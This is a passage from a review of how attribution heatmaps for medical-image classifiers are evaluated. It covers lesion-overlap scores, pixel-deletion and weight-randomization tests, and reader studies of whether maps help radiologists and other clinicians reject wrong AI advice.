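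Grad-CAM's energy lift was 0.86 bits lower in dense breasts than in others, which is a 45% lower ratio. But calcifications made up 58.7% of the lesions in dense breasts and 31.8% in the others, and the maps scored 1.81 bits lower on calcifications than on masses, which are solid lumps. Jaheen therefore used a regression to estimate the gap between dense and other breasts when lesion type, lesion size, breast size and several other features were the same.

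| Method | Gap in energy lift before adjustment (bits) | After the same adjustment for all methods | After a separate adjustment for each method |
|---|---|---|---|
| Grad-CAM | −0.86 | −0.15 | −0.17 |
| Integrated Gradients | −0.62 | +0.10 | −0.19 |
| Occlusion | −1.27 | −0.56 | −0.24 |

Of the adjusted gaps, only the −0.56 for occlusion was statistically significant, and it came mostly from one of the three network types. Grad-CAM's gap in the pointing game shrank from 14.1 to 7.6 hits per 100 cancers and was no longer significant once Jaheen corrected for the number of tests.

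Adjustment may remove too much of density's own effect, though. Dense tissue can hide masses, which may be one reason why the known cancers in dense breasts are so often calcifications. When Jaheen adjusted only for features that density could not have caused, Grad-CAM's gap was −0.51 bits. The adjustments matter for explaining the gap, but patients with dense breasts got worse maps whatever the cause.

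A random point is also a weak baseline, because diseases occur more often in some places than in others. In *Assessing the (Un)Trustworthiness of Saliency Maps for Localizing Abnormalities in Medical Imaging*, Arun, Gaw and colleagues (2020) used a stronger one. They averaged all the expert outlines from their training and validation images and used the result as the "map" for every test patient. This average mask shows where the disease usually is but contains no information about the individual patient.

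Each map's score was the area under its precision-recall curve, with 1 being perfect. Precision is the share of highlighted pixels that lie on the lesion, and recall is the share of the lesion's pixels that the map highlights. For pneumothorax, the average mask scored 0.142. Of eight attribution methods, only XRAI, which builds on Integrated Gradients and colours whole regions, did significantly better, scoring 0.224. Grad-CAM's score did not differ significantly from the mask's. For pneumonia, the average mask scored 0.465 and beat every method except XRAI, which scored 0.519.

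Networks trained on the outlines did better than all eight methods. A segmentation network scored 0.404 for pneumothorax and a detector scored 0.596 for pneumonia. Arun and colleagues therefore recommend detection or segmentation models for locating lesions.

### What lesion overlap measures

An attribution map is supposed to show which parts of an image a classifier used, but scoring it by its overlap with a lesion grades it as a detector. The map can miss the lesion either because the classifier did not use it or because the map shows incorrectly what the classifier used.

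In the study by Chapagai and colleagues, the transformer's maps were probably bad. Maps should locate findings better when the network has flagged them as present, since correct flags ought to rest on the lesion. The DenseNet's hit rate on the Stanford radiographs rose from 54.1% for all outlined findings to 68.7% for flagged ones, but the transformer's fell from 36.8% to 15.1%. The researchers also measured how strongly each map concentrated on the chest. On this measure, the transformer's LIME and SHAP maps agreed fairly well with each other but poorly with its Grad-CAM maps.

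In Jaheen's study, some of the misses seem to come from the classifiers themselves. Jaheen measured their reliance on the cancer without using any map. Software replaced the cancer and its 5 mm margin with a fill based on the surrounding tissue and recorded how far the malignancy score fell. It then did the same with up to five regions of the same shape elsewhere in the breast and subtracted their average drop from the drop for the cancer. A result above zero means that the classifier relied on the cancer more than on other tissue.

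The classifiers relied less on the cancer in dense breasts, even after adjustment for the mix of cases, although the adjusted result was exploratory and its confidence interval only just excluded zero. If a classifier relies less on the cancer, a faithful map should highlight the cancer less. Some of the poor localization in dense breasts may therefore accurately reflect how the classifiers worked. A developer who saw only the hit rates might replace the attribution method instead of improving the classifier.

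A map can also match radiologists' boxes without explaining the model. *Rethinking weakly supervised localization on chest radiographs* (2026) compares class activation maps with another map, PACE, on 984 boxes drawn by radiologists. PACE agreed better with the boxes when the required overlap was loose. But on all three types of network, it matched an occlusion map of the classifier, computed on a 16 by 16 grid, less well than the class activation map did. The paper concludes that PACE is "a localizer, not an explanation of the model".

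Some developers train classifiers with an added penalty for heatmaps that highlight areas outside the lesion. *Localization Gains from Explanation Regularization Should Not Be Interpreted as Faithfulness Gains* (2026) warns against treating the improved maps as proof that the classifier now relies on the lesion. Its example is a widely used set of brain tumour scans in which earlier work had predicted tumour type from information outside the tumour. A classifier trained on these scans could learn to produce a heatmap on the tumour while still using the rest of the image.

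The low scores that Cerekci and colleagues report mean that a radiologist who looked for the cancer at the brightest point of one of these maps would usually have looked in the wrong place. They also interpret the scores as evidence that attribution methods often fail to show how a network reaches its decisions, but their experiment cannot establish this because they did not test what the network used. Arun and colleagues are more careful on this point, acknowledging that a classifier may use a chest tube, much of which can lie outside the outline.

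### Removing pixels

A deletion test measures faithfulness by removing parts of the image in the order the map ranks them, highest first. If the ranking is right, the classifier's confidence falls quickly. Researchers plot confidence against the share of the image removed and calculate the area under the curve. A smaller area is better. An insertion test starts with an empty image and restores the highest-ranked parts first, so a faster rise in confidence is better.

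Removing part of an image leaves a gap that something has to fill, and the filling can itself lower the score, as the grey square can in occlusion. Poolpol, Detjen and Petersen (2026), in *Faithful Faithfulness Evaluations*, measured this effect on a transformer that classifies breast MRI scans. A transformer works on separate patches, so they could also leave a patch out of its attention calculations instead of filling it. The table gives the areas for three of the methods they compared and for removal in random order.

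| Order of removal | Patches filled with black | Patches dropped from attention |
|---|---|---|
| Random | 0.355 | 0.512 |
| Grad-CAM | 0.347 | 0.336 |
| Gradient Attention Rollout | 0.346 | 0.336 |
| HiResCAM | 0.358 | 0.417 |

With black filling, the maps look hardly better than a random order, but all three clearly beat it when patches are dropped. Someone who ran only the black-filling version might have concluded that attribution maps are worthless for this network.

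HiResCAM did worse than Grad-CAM here, but its guarantee of exact values does not apply to this transformer. The classifier was also weak, with 57% accuracy across three classes, and Poolpol and colleagues do not know whether the ranking would hold for a stronger one.

Most of the class-specific methods in the study highlighted the lesion on malignant scans, but their deletion scores differed widely, so looking at the maps would not have shown which methods ranked the patches best.

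Jaheen replaced pixels with values interpolated from their neighbours, which leaves fewer artificial edges. Removing the highest-ranked pixels lowered the score more than removing the lowest-ranked ones in 94% to 99% of views. So nearly every map contained some correct information about what the classifier used, even though Grad-CAM's peak missed more than half of the cancers in dense breasts. This is a modest standard, since a map can pass the test and still get much of the order between the highest and lowest pixels wrong.

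*Attention Without Grounding* (2026) combines both kinds of test in an audit of medical vision-language models, which answer questions about images in words. The first test checks whether a map overlaps the expert's box more than it overlaps shifted, distant or randomly sized boxes. The second compares the map with radiologists' outlines pixel by pixel. The third hides 256 patches of the image, one at a time, to see whether the highlighted ones affect the output. Every vision-language model failed at least one test. The ordinary chest radiograph classifiers used as controls passed all three, so the newer models' failures do not show that attribution maps are unreliable in general.

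### Randomizing the network

Researchers can also test a map by altering the network instead of the image. If a map depends on what the network has learned, it should change when random numbers replace the learned weights. Adebayo, Gilmer and colleagues introduced this test in *Sanity Checks for Saliency Maps* (2018). They randomized the layers of a classifier of everyday photographs one after another, from output to input, and compared the map at each stage with the original map.

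A second test used networks trained on shuffled labels. Such a network can memorize its training images, but it does no better than guessing on new ones. If a network trained on CT scans with randomly assigned diagnoses produced the same maps as one trained on the real diagnoses, the maps could not be explaining any relation between a scan and its diagnosis.

Simple gradient maps and Grad-CAM changed in both tests. Guided Backpropagation, which discards negative gradients during the backward pass through the network, barely changed even when every weight was random. Guided Grad-CAM, which multiplies the Guided Backpropagation and Grad-CAM maps together, also barely changed. Both methods produced maps that resembled the output of an edge detector, a filter that traces sharp transitions in an image without using a trained network. Organs and lesions have edges too, so such a map can look convincing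 on a scan even if it is unrelated to anything the classifier learned.

Integrated Gradients maps of a bird still showed the bird after Adebayo and colleagues had randomized much of the network, because the method multiplies gradients by the image. But the randomization scrambled the signs of the values, so pixels that had counted for the class could now count against it. A display that shows only the strength of the values would not show this change.

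Grad-CAM passed the test by Adebayo and colleagues, but by structural similarity, one of their measures, its maps from the randomized network stayed about as close to the originals as those of Guided Backpropagation. Arun and colleagues used the same measure on chest radiographs but set a separate threshold for each method. To pass, a method's map from the randomized network had to resemble the original less than its maps of two different patients usually resemble each other.

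Grad-CAM passed by this standard for both pneumothorax and pneumonia. XRAI had the best overlap with the lesions in both datasets, but it failed in both because its maps stayed too similar after the network had lost everything it had learned. A developer choosing by localization alone would have picked XRAI.

Guided Backpropagation and Guided Grad-CAM passed Arun and colleagues' test, which contradicts the earlier result. *Revisiting Sanity Checks for Saliency Maps* (2021) found that the outcome of the randomization test depends on the images and the task. Guided Backpropagation also passed on tasks built so that each image contains several objects but only one determines the label. Later work therefore supports the finding that Grad-CAM passes, but casts doubt on the finding that Guided Backpropagation fails.

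In 2026, Chapagai and colleagues randomized layers of a DenseNet and a transformer to test whether the Grad-CAM maps would change. Both networks passed. After the researchers randomized the final classification layer, the average correlation between old and new maps was 0.030 for the DenseNet and −0.125 for the transformer. The DenseNet was almost certain to pass, because Grad-CAM takes its channel weights from the classification layer. The researchers then randomized the last block of layers but not the rest of the network.

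Passing the test therefore rules out one gross failure and establishes little else. Grad-CAM passes, but in the experiment by Taimeskhanov and colleagues it coloured a strip of the image that could not affect the score.

Arun and colleagues also compared maps from two separately trained networks of the same design. On a scale where identical pictures score 1, two segmentation networks for pneumothorax scored 0.976, while the attribution methods ranged from 0.176 to 0.643. The researchers count the low scores against the maps, but part of the difference may come from the networks themselves. Two classifiers can reach the same answer from different evidence, and faithful maps should then differ. The outputs of segmentation networks have less room to differ because training specifies the shape they should produce.

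### Maps as warnings of wrong scores

Even an imperfect map would be useful if it looked odd whenever the classifier was wrong. Chapagai and colleagues tested this under the conditions of a hospital that has just installed a classifier, where nobody has outlined the lesions. They measured plausibility by anatomical enrichment, which software can calculate without an expert. It is the share of the map's total attribution that falls on the chest, divided by the share of the image that the chest fills. If the chest fills 60% of the image and gets 90% of the attribution, enrichment is 1.5. A uniform map has an enrichment of 1.

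They concentrated on flags, the cases in which a network called a finding present. Between 47% and 66% of flags were false alarms, depending on the network and site. They calculated the chance that a correct flag would have a higher enrichment than a false one, where 0.5 is no better than guessing. For the DenseNet, it was 0.484 at NIH, 0.487 at Stanford and 0.618 in Hanoi. A much simpler signal, the distance between the network's score and its threshold, reached 0.646, 0.607 and 0.685 at the same sites.

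Even a weak signal can help detect errors if it adds information that other signals lack. The researchers used NIH patients to fit a formula that predicts errors from two measures of confidence: the score's distance from the threshold, and how closely the network's scores for a radiograph and its mirror image agree. They fitted a second formula that also included enrichment, and compared the two on other patients. Adding enrichment improved error detection for flags by at most 0.005 at any site, and the confidence intervals rule out an improvement of more than 0.011. For the DenseNet in Hanoi, adding enrichment made error detection worse by 0.023.

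The DenseNet got worse in Hanoi because the relation between enrichment and correctness had reversed. At NIH, flags with more concentrated maps were slightly more often wrong, so the formula counted concentration against a flag, but in Hanoi such flags were more often right. LIME and SHAP maps showed the same reversal, which suggests Grad-CAM was not the cause.

Much of the reversal probably comes from the mix of findings. Suppose flags for an enlarged heart always have concentrated maps and flags for fluid around the lung always have diffuse ones. Concentrated maps will then be associated with errors at a hospital where most of the heart flags are wrong, and with correct results at one where most are right. The map does not help to tell a right heart flag from a wrong one at either hospital. The data fit this explanation, since enrichment was close to useless within individual findings at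 both NIH and Hanoi.

Refitting the formula with labelled local cases did not make the approach work for flags, but it helped somewhat with missed findings, by 0.024 to 0.052 in three of the four combinations of network and new site. Missed findings tended to have more concentrated maps than correct negatives, because the network had detected real evidence, but not enough to reach the threshold.

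In Hanoi, 56.6% of the DenseNet's flags were false. Keeping only the half farthest from the threshold reduced this to 42.1%, while keeping the half with the highest enrichment reduced it to 50.3%.

Enrichment is a crude measure, which limits what the result shows. A map centred on the left lung gets a high value even if the disease is in the right lung, a mismatch a radiologist would notice. Chapagai and colleagues also did not test other signals, such as disagreement between attribution methods, which was large in their data. Experiments with readers are needed to show whether a person looking at the maps would catch more errors. Pesapane and colleagues found no such experiment among the 14 mammography studies in their review.

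### When localization is the right test

A radiologist who uses a heatmap to find a lesion needs it to highlight the lesion. If the model relied on a chest drain, a faithful map would highlight the drain and direct the radiologist to the wrong place, so a map from PACE might be more useful. For this purpose, overlap with an expert's outline is the right measure, and low hit rates are a defect whether the network or the attribution method causes them.

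Anyone who defends attribution maps on these grounds has to show that a map does better than a picture of where the disease usually is, which most of the methods tested by Arun and colleagues did not do. They also have to justify using a map instead of a detector or a segmentation model. The map's main advantage over those models is that its classifier can be trained without outlines of the disease.

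Localization scores can also help a developer who doesn't plan to use the maps to locate disease. If a classifier's maps rarely fall on the disease across hundreds of outlined cases, the classifier may have learned a shortcut. The developer can check with a test like Jaheen's, which fills in the lesion and measures how much the classifier's score drops. Hit rates are an easy way to decide which classifiers to test first.

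The average hit rate probably overstates how much the maps would help a radiologist search an image. The DenseNet's maps were nearly always right for an enlarged heart, but few radiologists need help finding one. Maps would be most valuable for small lesions, where Grad-CAM fell furthest behind the radiologists in CheXlocalize.

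## Reader studies that showed real attribution maps

Chapagai and colleagues found that a simple automatic measure of where a map's colour falls did little to separate right flags from wrong ones. A radiologist can do more with a map, checking whether the coloured tissue looks diseased and comparing it with the rest of the scan before accepting or rejecting the advice. Several groups have given clinicians maps from working classifiers to test whether this improves decisions. The results range from half as many mistakes caused by wrong advice to no measurable effect.

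In *An experimental machine learning study investigating the decision-making process*, 106 radiographers and students read X-rays without help and with a Grad-CAM map and the network's diagnosis shown together, so the study cannot separate the map's effect from that of the diagnosis.

### Deliberately wrong advice on mammograms

The largest reported effect comes from *Evaluating cognitive biases in AI-assisted mammography interpretation* (Pesapane, Latronico and colleagues, *European Radiology*, 2026). According to *AI can mislead radiologists*, a trade-press report from AuntMinnieEurope, six breast radiologists in Milan, two each with low, medium and high experience, read the same 200 mammograms in three sessions at least a month apart. They worked unaided in the first session, with an AI recommendation in the second, and with the recommendation and a Grad-CAM map in the third.

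The recommendations resembled BI-RADS categories, the scale on which radiologists grade breast findings. Category 3 means "probably benign" and usually leads to an early follow-up scan, while category 4 means "suspicious" and usually leads to a biopsy. The researchers shifted 30% of the recommendations by one category without telling the radiologists. In some of these cases the advice appeared before the radiologist had formed an opinion, and in others afterwards. Each group contained 180 readings, or 30 cases for each of the six readers.

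| Type of mistake | Advice only | Advice and Grad-CAM map |
|---|---|---|
| Following wrong advice shown before the reader's own decision | 65 of 180 (36.1%) | 32 of 180 (17.8%) |
| Changing a correct first reading to match wrong advice | 61 of 180 (33.9%) | 31 of 180 (17.2%) |

The two least experienced radiologists improved most, from 41.7% to 20.0% on the cases where the advice came first. The two most experienced still made a biased decision in about one in six altered cases.

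The researchers' adjusted analysis gives a smaller effect than the raw counts in the table. When advice was shown first, the adjusted odds ratio is 0.56 (95% confidence interval 0.44 to 0.71), where 1 would mean the map made no difference. The raw counts give an odds ratio of 0.38, which is below that interval.

The order of the sessions allows another explanation. Every radiologist used the map last, after reading every mammogram twice and after a session in which nearly a third of the AI's recommendations were off by a category. A radiologist who noticed some of these errors could have become more sceptical by the third session even without a map. A month's gap makes individual mammograms harder to remember, but a radiologist could still remember that the AI is sometimes wrong. If half of the radiologists had used the map in the second session and the advice alone in the third, the researchers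 could have separated the effect of the map from that of experience.

On the unaltered cases, the radiologists' accuracy rose from 86.2% unaided to 90.1% with the advice and the map. They had therefore not started to reject all of the AI's advice. But this comparison again tests the advice and the map together, so it does not show whether the map made them reject some good advice they would otherwise have followed.

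### Which prediction the map explained

Suppose the network puts a lesion in category 4 but the researchers display category 3. The software could show the original map for category 4 or compute a new one for category 3, since Grad-CAM works for any category the network scores. AuntMinnieEurope does not specify which kind of map accompanied the altered recommendations, and the choice affects what the result means.

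If the study altered the AI's recommendation but kept the original map, the radiologist might see a strong patch on the lesion beside a reassuring recommendation. The experiment would have created this mismatch, which could alert the radiologist that something was wrong. When a network makes a real mistake, the wrong recommendation and its map come from the same calculation, so there is no such mismatch to notice. The study would therefore probably overstate how well maps protect against real errors.

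A new map for category 3 would remove this clue, but it would explain a category that the network had not scored highest. When a network makes a real mistake, the map shown with it is for the highest-scoring category. That map may look more convincing than one for a lower-scoring category, although nobody has tested this on these mammograms.

The researchers present their result as a controlled demonstration, not an estimate of how often radiologists follow wrong advice in practice. Half the women in the study had cancer, and the AI was wrong far more often than a product in clinical use would be. In a later article, *What should we teach radiology residents now that the algorithm reads too?*, Pesapane warns that a map shows "where, not why" and can make a wrong assessment feel more convincing. Pesapane advises radiologists to treat a map as a prompt to look again, never as reassurance.

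### Adding a map to the network's own answers

Jin, Fatehi and colleagues (2024), in *Evaluating the Clinical Utility of Artificial Intelligence Assistance and its Explanation*, left the network's answers unchanged. They recruited 35 neurosurgeons in Canada, 21 of them still in training, and asked each to read 25 brain MRI scans; 29 of the neurosurgeons finished. Every patient had a glioma, a type of brain tumour, and the neurosurgeons had to decide whether it was a glioblastoma, the most aggressive grade, or a lower-grade tumour. The network, a three-dimensional convolutional classifier, was right on 22 of the 25 scans.

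For each scan, the neurosurgeons gave their own judgement, then could revise it after seeing the network's answer and again after seeing an attribution map. The map came from SmoothGrad, which adds random noise to many copies of a scan, computes a gradient map for each copy and averages the results. Jin and colleagues had tested 16 attribution methods on this network and chosen SmoothGrad because it reflected the network's decisions most faithfully. The study's results are therefore unlikely to be due to an obviously unfaithful method.

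The neurosurgeons' average accuracy was 82.5% unaided, 87.7% with the network's answer and 88.5% with the map. Only the answer's contribution was statistically significant. The map's gain of 0.8 percentage points amounts to a fifth of a scan per neurosurgeon. The neurosurgeons changed their answers only when they disagreed with the network, and they ended up about as accurate as the network, which scored 88.0%.

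The map had few opportunities to help because only three of the network's answers were wrong. Rejecting one more of them would have raised a neurosurgeon's accuracy by 4 points, so the test could have detected a large benefit but not a modest one. The task also put the map at a disadvantage, because a glioblastoma and a lower-grade tumour are both visible masses, and a highlighted patch on the mass is compatible with either answer. Jin and colleagues make a related point, attributing the result to the maps' lack of reasons, context or description of clinical features.

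The neurosurgeons also rated how well each map agreed with their clinical judgement, from 0 to 10. Among the examples Jin and colleagues show, the map for a lower-grade tumour that the network graded correctly averaged 3.13, and the map for another that it got wrong averaged 6.65. They chose these examples to illustrate the range, and they raise a doubt about the true grade of the second tumour. A neurosurgeon who used agreement as a guide on these two scans would still have rejected the right answer and accepted the one marked wrong.

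A study of breast lesions had a similar result. In *Algorithmic transparency and interpretability measures improve radiologists’ performance in BI-RADS 4 classification*, Jungmann, Ziegelmayer and colleagues (2022) asked four radiologists to classify 200 suspicious masses on mammograms as benign or malignant. Biopsies had shown that 99 were malignant. A ResNet50, a common convolutional classifier, had a sensitivity of 76% and specificity of 70% on the same masses.

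Unusually, the radiologists saw an occlusion map first and then the network's prediction and its certainty. They could revise their answer after each step.

Radiologists' average accuracy was 75.0% without help, 75.3% with the map, and 77.8% with the map, prediction and certainty together. Only the 77.8% was significantly better than unaided reading. The 75.3% is inconsistent with the sensitivity of 76.3% and specificity of 76.7% reported for the same step, which imply an accuracy of about 76.5%. However, 55% of the changes that radiologists made because of the map alone were wrong, which should have lowered their accuracy. Whatever the correct figure is, there is no good evidence here that the map alone helped.

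The maps could hardly have helped anyone find a lesion, because the researchers had already cropped each image around the mass. Much of the colour fell on the border between the mass and the surrounding tissue, which the radiologists at first found unintuitive. They reported revising their answers when a certainty of 70% to 80% came with a plausible map. A plausible map may therefore have made them more willing to accept the advice. Jungmann and colleagues cannot confirm this, because nobody saw the prediction and certainty without the map.

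Maps can also affect the grading of healthy and diseased patients differently, as Sayres, Taly and colleagues (2019) found in *Using a Deep Learning Algorithm and Integrated Gradients Explanation to Assist Grading for Diabetic Retinopathy*. Ten ophthalmologists graded the severity of diabetic retinopathy, which is damage to the retina caused by diabetes, on 1,796 retinal photographs under three conditions: unaided, with a neural network's predicted grades, and with those grades plus an Integrated Gradients map.

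The grades alone made the ophthalmologists more accurate overall. With both grades and maps, they were more accurate than they were unaided for patients with retinopathy, but less accurate for patients without it. One possible reason is that a map can draw attention to part of a healthy retina, which a reader may then mistake for a sign of disease.

For moderate or worse retinopathy, adding the map to the grades raised average sensitivity from 87.5% to 88.7% and lowered specificity from 96.1% to 95.5%. These differences are small and uncertain. If they were real, and 100 of 1,000 patients had disease at this level, the maps would help find about one more patient but also cause about five more false alarms. A study that includes mostly diseased eyes could therefore make maps look more useful than they would be in screening, where most people are healthy.

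Location matters more when the task is to find a small lesion. In *Explainable active reinforcement deep learning improves lung cancer detection from CT images* (2026), three radiologists assessed 912 CT images first without Grad-CAM maps and then with them. Their accuracy rose from 96.7% to 99.9%, or from about 30 errors to one, and their reading time fell by about a quarter. The maps' highest points fell on the lesion 91% of the time, more than twice the rate that Cerekci and colleagues found for Grad-CAM on mammograms.

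A map this accurate could work much like a detector's output. But the radiologists always saw the map on their second reading, and rereading alone might have helped them find some of the missed lesions and read faster. A second reading without the map would have measured the effect of rereading.

### When the map and the advice disagree

Kayser, Menzat and colleagues (2024), in *Fool Me Once?*, avoided the problem of a fixed order by randomizing the order of conditions for each participant. They recruited 85 doctors and medical students who had training in reading chest X-rays but were not specialist radiologists. Each read 80 X-rays on which a DenseNet had suggested a finding, such as pneumonia. They saw 20 X-rays with only the suggestion, 20 with a Grad-CAM map added, 20 with a written explanation added and 20 with both added.

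A trained model produced all the suggestions, maps and texts. The researchers selected cases so that 30% of the suggestions were wrong. With 85 participants, this gave about 510 readings of wrong advice in each condition, compared with 180 for each type of bias in the Milan study.

Averaged over all cases, the participants were about equally accurate in the four conditions, but this average combines opposite effects. Three radiologists had rated how much correct clinical information each explanation contained, from 1 to 7. The researchers split the explanations at the median rating and gave an example of each combination of advice and explanation.

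| Advice | Poorly rated explanation | Highly rated explanation |
|---|---|---|
| Wrong | The model suggested atelectasis, and poor explanations helped readers notice the error | The model suggested bleeding in the lung, and good explanations led readers to agree |
| Right | The model suggested aspiration (inhaled material in the lungs), and poor explanations made readers less accurate | The model suggested pneumonia, and readers were highly accurate |

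When the quality of a map did not match the correctness of the advice, participants were 4.9 percentage points less accurate than without any explanation. When the two did match, the clearest gain came from showing a map and a text together, which made participants 4.5 points more accurate than the map alone.

These ratings measure whether an explanation is medically correct, not whether it is faithful to the network. If a network relied on a chest drain, a faithful map would highlight the drain and get a poor rating, and a reader might reject a correct diagnosis because of it. A network can also use a real abnormality but give it the wrong name. Its map would then fall on diseased tissue, and checking the location closely would make the wrong diagnosis seem more convincing.

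The overall result also depends on how often such mismatches occur. Kayser and colleagues chose their cases so that low, middling and high ratings were about equally common. The maps might help in a hospital where poor maps nearly always accompany wrong advice, and might do harm in one where misleading maps are common. The study shows what happens in each situation, but not how often each occurs in practice.

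When the classifier's suggestion was wrong, participants were 6.2 points less accurate with a written explanation than with a map. They still preferred the written explanations and ranked the maps last on average, slightly below no explanation. They also judged the model with maps to be 17% less accurate than the model with written explanations, although the same classifier made all the suggestions.

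Ud Din, Kemna and colleagues (2026), in *Which explainable AI methods in medical imaging are clinically impactful?*, reviewed 51 evaluations by clinicians and found that attribution maps were more often linked to better opinions of the AI than to better decisions. In the study by Kayser and colleagues, however, the maps were not linked to better opinions. The explanation that participants liked best in that study was also the one that misled them most, which shows why opinions are a poor substitute for measuring decisions.

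### Explanations of a biased model

An attribution map should be most useful when a network relies on a shortcut, because a faithful map can expose it. In *Measuring the Impact of AI in the Diagnosis of Hospitalized Patients*, Jabbour, Fouhey and colleagues (2023) tested whether clinicians would notice the shortcut. According to The Hospitalist, they recruited hospital physicians, nurse practitioners and physician assistants in 13 US states and showed them nine written cases of patients with acute respiratory failure. The clinicians had to judge whether each patient had pneumonia, heart failure or chronic obstructive pulmonary disease, a long-term narrowing of the airways.

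The researchers randomly assigned 226 clinicians to see AI predictions with explanations and 231 to see predictions without them. Some predictions came from a standard model and others from a model deliberately given a systematic bias. Comparing the two groups separates the effect of the explanations from the effect of the predictions, and no clinician read a case with an explanation after already reading it without one.

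Compared with unaided diagnosis, the standard model raised accuracy by 2.9 percentage points without explanations and by 4.4 points with them. The biased model lowered accuracy by 11.3 points without explanations and by 9.1 points with them. The difference of about 2 points between the groups shown the biased model was not statistically significant. Its confidence interval ran from a loss of 2.7 points to a gain of 7.2, so the explanations may have helped moderately but did not restore all the lost accuracy.

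According to the University of Michigan's *Clinicians could be fooled by biased AI, despite explanations*, the explanations highlighted irrelevant information, such as low bone density in patients over 80. To benefit from them, a clinician had to notice that the colour was on bone, work out that the model was using bone density as a sign of age, and conclude that its score was poor evidence about the lungs. The clinician then had to make the diagnosis without that score. A mistake at any step would leave the clinician with the wrong advice.

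The phrase "image-based AI model explanations" in the abstract leaves unclear how the researchers produced the pictures for the biased model. They could have trained a network to have the bias and computed maps from it, or they could have prepared pictures to illustrate the bias. If the pictures were simulated, the result would show how clinicians respond when a shortcut is clearly disclosed, not how well a particular attribution method discloses one. The practical lesson is much the same in both cases. If clinicians do not recover when the picture plainly shows the shortcut, a coarser or less faithful map is unlikely to help them.

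Radiologists might do better. Because they look at bones and soft tissue on chest X-rays every day, they may find it stranger than a hospital physician would when a pneumonia model highlights those areas. Jabbour and colleagues' result therefore applies most directly to clinicians who use imaging without specializing in it.

### Why the results differ

The studies that tested a map against a condition without it disagree most where their designs differ.

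| Study | Source of the wrong advice | Change with the map |
|---|---|---|
| Milan mammography study | Researchers shifted the recommendation by one category | Readers followed wrong advice shown first 18.3 points less often |
| Jin and colleagues | The network's own errors | Accuracy rose 0.8 points, not significant |
| Jungmann and colleagues | No advice yet, as the map came first | Accuracy rose 0.3 points, not significant |
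| Sayres and colleagues | The network's own errors | Sensitivity rose 1.2 points and specificity fell 0.6 |
| Kayser and colleagues | The network's own errors, in cases chosen by the researchers | No significant overall difference in accuracy |
| Jabbour and colleagues | A deliberately biased model | Accuracy rose about 2 points, not significant |

Only one study found a large effect, and in that study the researchers changed the network's advice after the network had produced it. If the maps still explained the original predictions, the Milan radiologists had a clue that the neurosurgeons and the chest X-ray readers did not have.

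Practice is another possible cause. Sayres and colleagues found that their ophthalmologists graded faster as the experiment went on in every condition, and that grading time fell most sharply with maps. Jungmann and colleagues' radiologists also grew more comfortable with the maps as they used them. Readers who always see the map last benefit from the earlier practice. In a short experiment, readers new to the maps may not have learned to use them, so a null result after 25 scans does not rule out a difference after a year's experience.

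The choice of outcome also affects the results. The Milan figures count only cases with wrong advice, so a radiologist who ignored the AI would do very well on them. Accuracy over all cases also counts errors made by rejecting good advice. In Kayser and colleagues' data, participants did better with maps than with texts when the advice was wrong, but they were 6.6 points less accurate with maps when the advice was right and the explanation poor. Some of the apparent improvement in error detection may therefore be a general reluctance to agree with the AI.

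Whether a map can reveal an error depends on the type of error. If a network calls a healthy lung diseased because of a chest drain, the location of the colour reveals the mistake. If it correctly finds a mass but gives it the wrong grade, the colour is in the right place and the reader gets no warning. The neurosurgeons and the readers of the cropped mammograms mainly faced this second kind of error. A one-category shift on a mammogram is also hard to detect from location, because categories 3 and 4 can describe the same lesion. The size of the Milan effect is therefore more surprising, which is a further reason to suspect that session order or mismatched maps contributed to it.

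Small samples make all these comparisons less certain. Ud Din and colleagues rate any study with fewer than ten clinicians as at high risk of bias, a threshold they acknowledge is somewhat arbitrary. By that rule, the Milan study, the study of cropped mammograms and the lung CT study are all high-risk. Each Milan percentage is based on 180 readings by six people, so one or two radiologists changing their habits could noticeably shift the result. The larger studies by Jin, Kayser and Jabbour and their colleagues found no significant overall benefit from adding a map or image-based explanation to wrong or mostly right advice, but none tested breast radiologists.

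Adding a map also gives readers more to look at and a reason to return to the scan. Kayser and colleagues' participants took 39.6 seconds per X-ray with a map and 36.0 without one. A reader might catch an error in those extra seconds even if the map contained no useful information. Comparing a real map with no map cannot separate this effect from the effect of the map's content. To separate them, a study would need to show some readers a similar-looking map from another patient, with the same advice and the same time to reconsider.

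## Reader studies that showed marks made by the researchers

Researchers who test a working classifier can't choose which patients it gets wrong, and it may make too few errors for an experiment. The network in the neurosurgery study by Jin and colleagues misjudged only three of 25 scans. Some researchers therefore simulate the AI, writing its advice and drawing the boxes, arrows or heatmaps themselves. This lets them decide how often the advice is wrong, for which patients, and where each mark falls.

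Ud Din and colleagues reviewed 51 evaluations, of which only six explicitly measured whether explanations make clinicians less likely to accept wrong advice. Two of the six found a benefit, two found harm, one found no effect and one had mixed results.

These experiments measure how clinicians respond to marks they believe an AI made. The drawback is that no model produced the marks. A simulated mark is therefore neither an output overlay, because no model predicted a lesion there, nor an attribution map, because there is no score for it to explain. Several of the papers nevertheless call their marks "explanations".

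### A sham AI for lung cancer

In *Can incorrect artificial intelligence (AI) results impact radiologists* (Bernstein, Atalay and colleagues, 2023), six radiologists read the same 90 chest radiographs in each of four sessions, held at least a month apart. Half of the patients had lung cancer. For each radiograph, the radiologists decided whether the patient needed a follow-up CT scan.

The readers had no help in the first session. In the other three, the word "Normal" or "Abnormal" appeared in the corner of the image, and the experimenter also read it aloud. The researchers said that each session tested a different AI program, but there was no program, and Michael Atalay, a chest radiologist and co-author, had chosen every result. He gave wrong results for 12 patients, marking four with cancer as normal and eight without cancer as abnormal.

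In one session, the researchers said the AI's result would be deleted after each reading. In the other two, they said it would stay in the patient's file. In the last session, they also showed a box around the suspicious area whenever the result was "Abnormal".

The researchers analysed results from only five of the six radiologists, because one had doubted the cover story. All six are listed as authors on the paper, but they learned of the deception only after the last session.

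| Session | Cancers missed when the advice said "Normal" | Needless CT scans when the advice said "Abnormal" |
|---|---|---|
| No AI | 2.7% | 51.4% |
| Advice kept on file, no box | 33.0% | 86.0% |
| Advice deleted, no box | 26.7% | 80.5% |
| Advice kept on file, with boxes | 20.7% | 80.5% |

The first row, in which radiologists read without AI, is the baseline for interpreting the other three. In The Brown Daily Herald's *Brown researchers study effects of AI on radiologist performance* (2023), study co-author Grayson Baird criticises a German and Dutch mammography study for lacking this baseline. Its radiologists did worse when the AI's advice was wrong, but they never read the same mammograms without AI, so the mammograms with wrong advice may have been harder to read.

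In that study, by Dratsch and colleagues, inexperienced readers rated 79.7% of mammograms correctly when the advice was right and 19.8% when it was wrong. The review *Augmentation or erosion?* credits the study with strong internal validity, but notes that it too used a simulated system, so it measured responses to advice that was only presented as coming from AI. Baird's objection is fair, but harder mammograms alone are unlikely to explain the 60-point gap.

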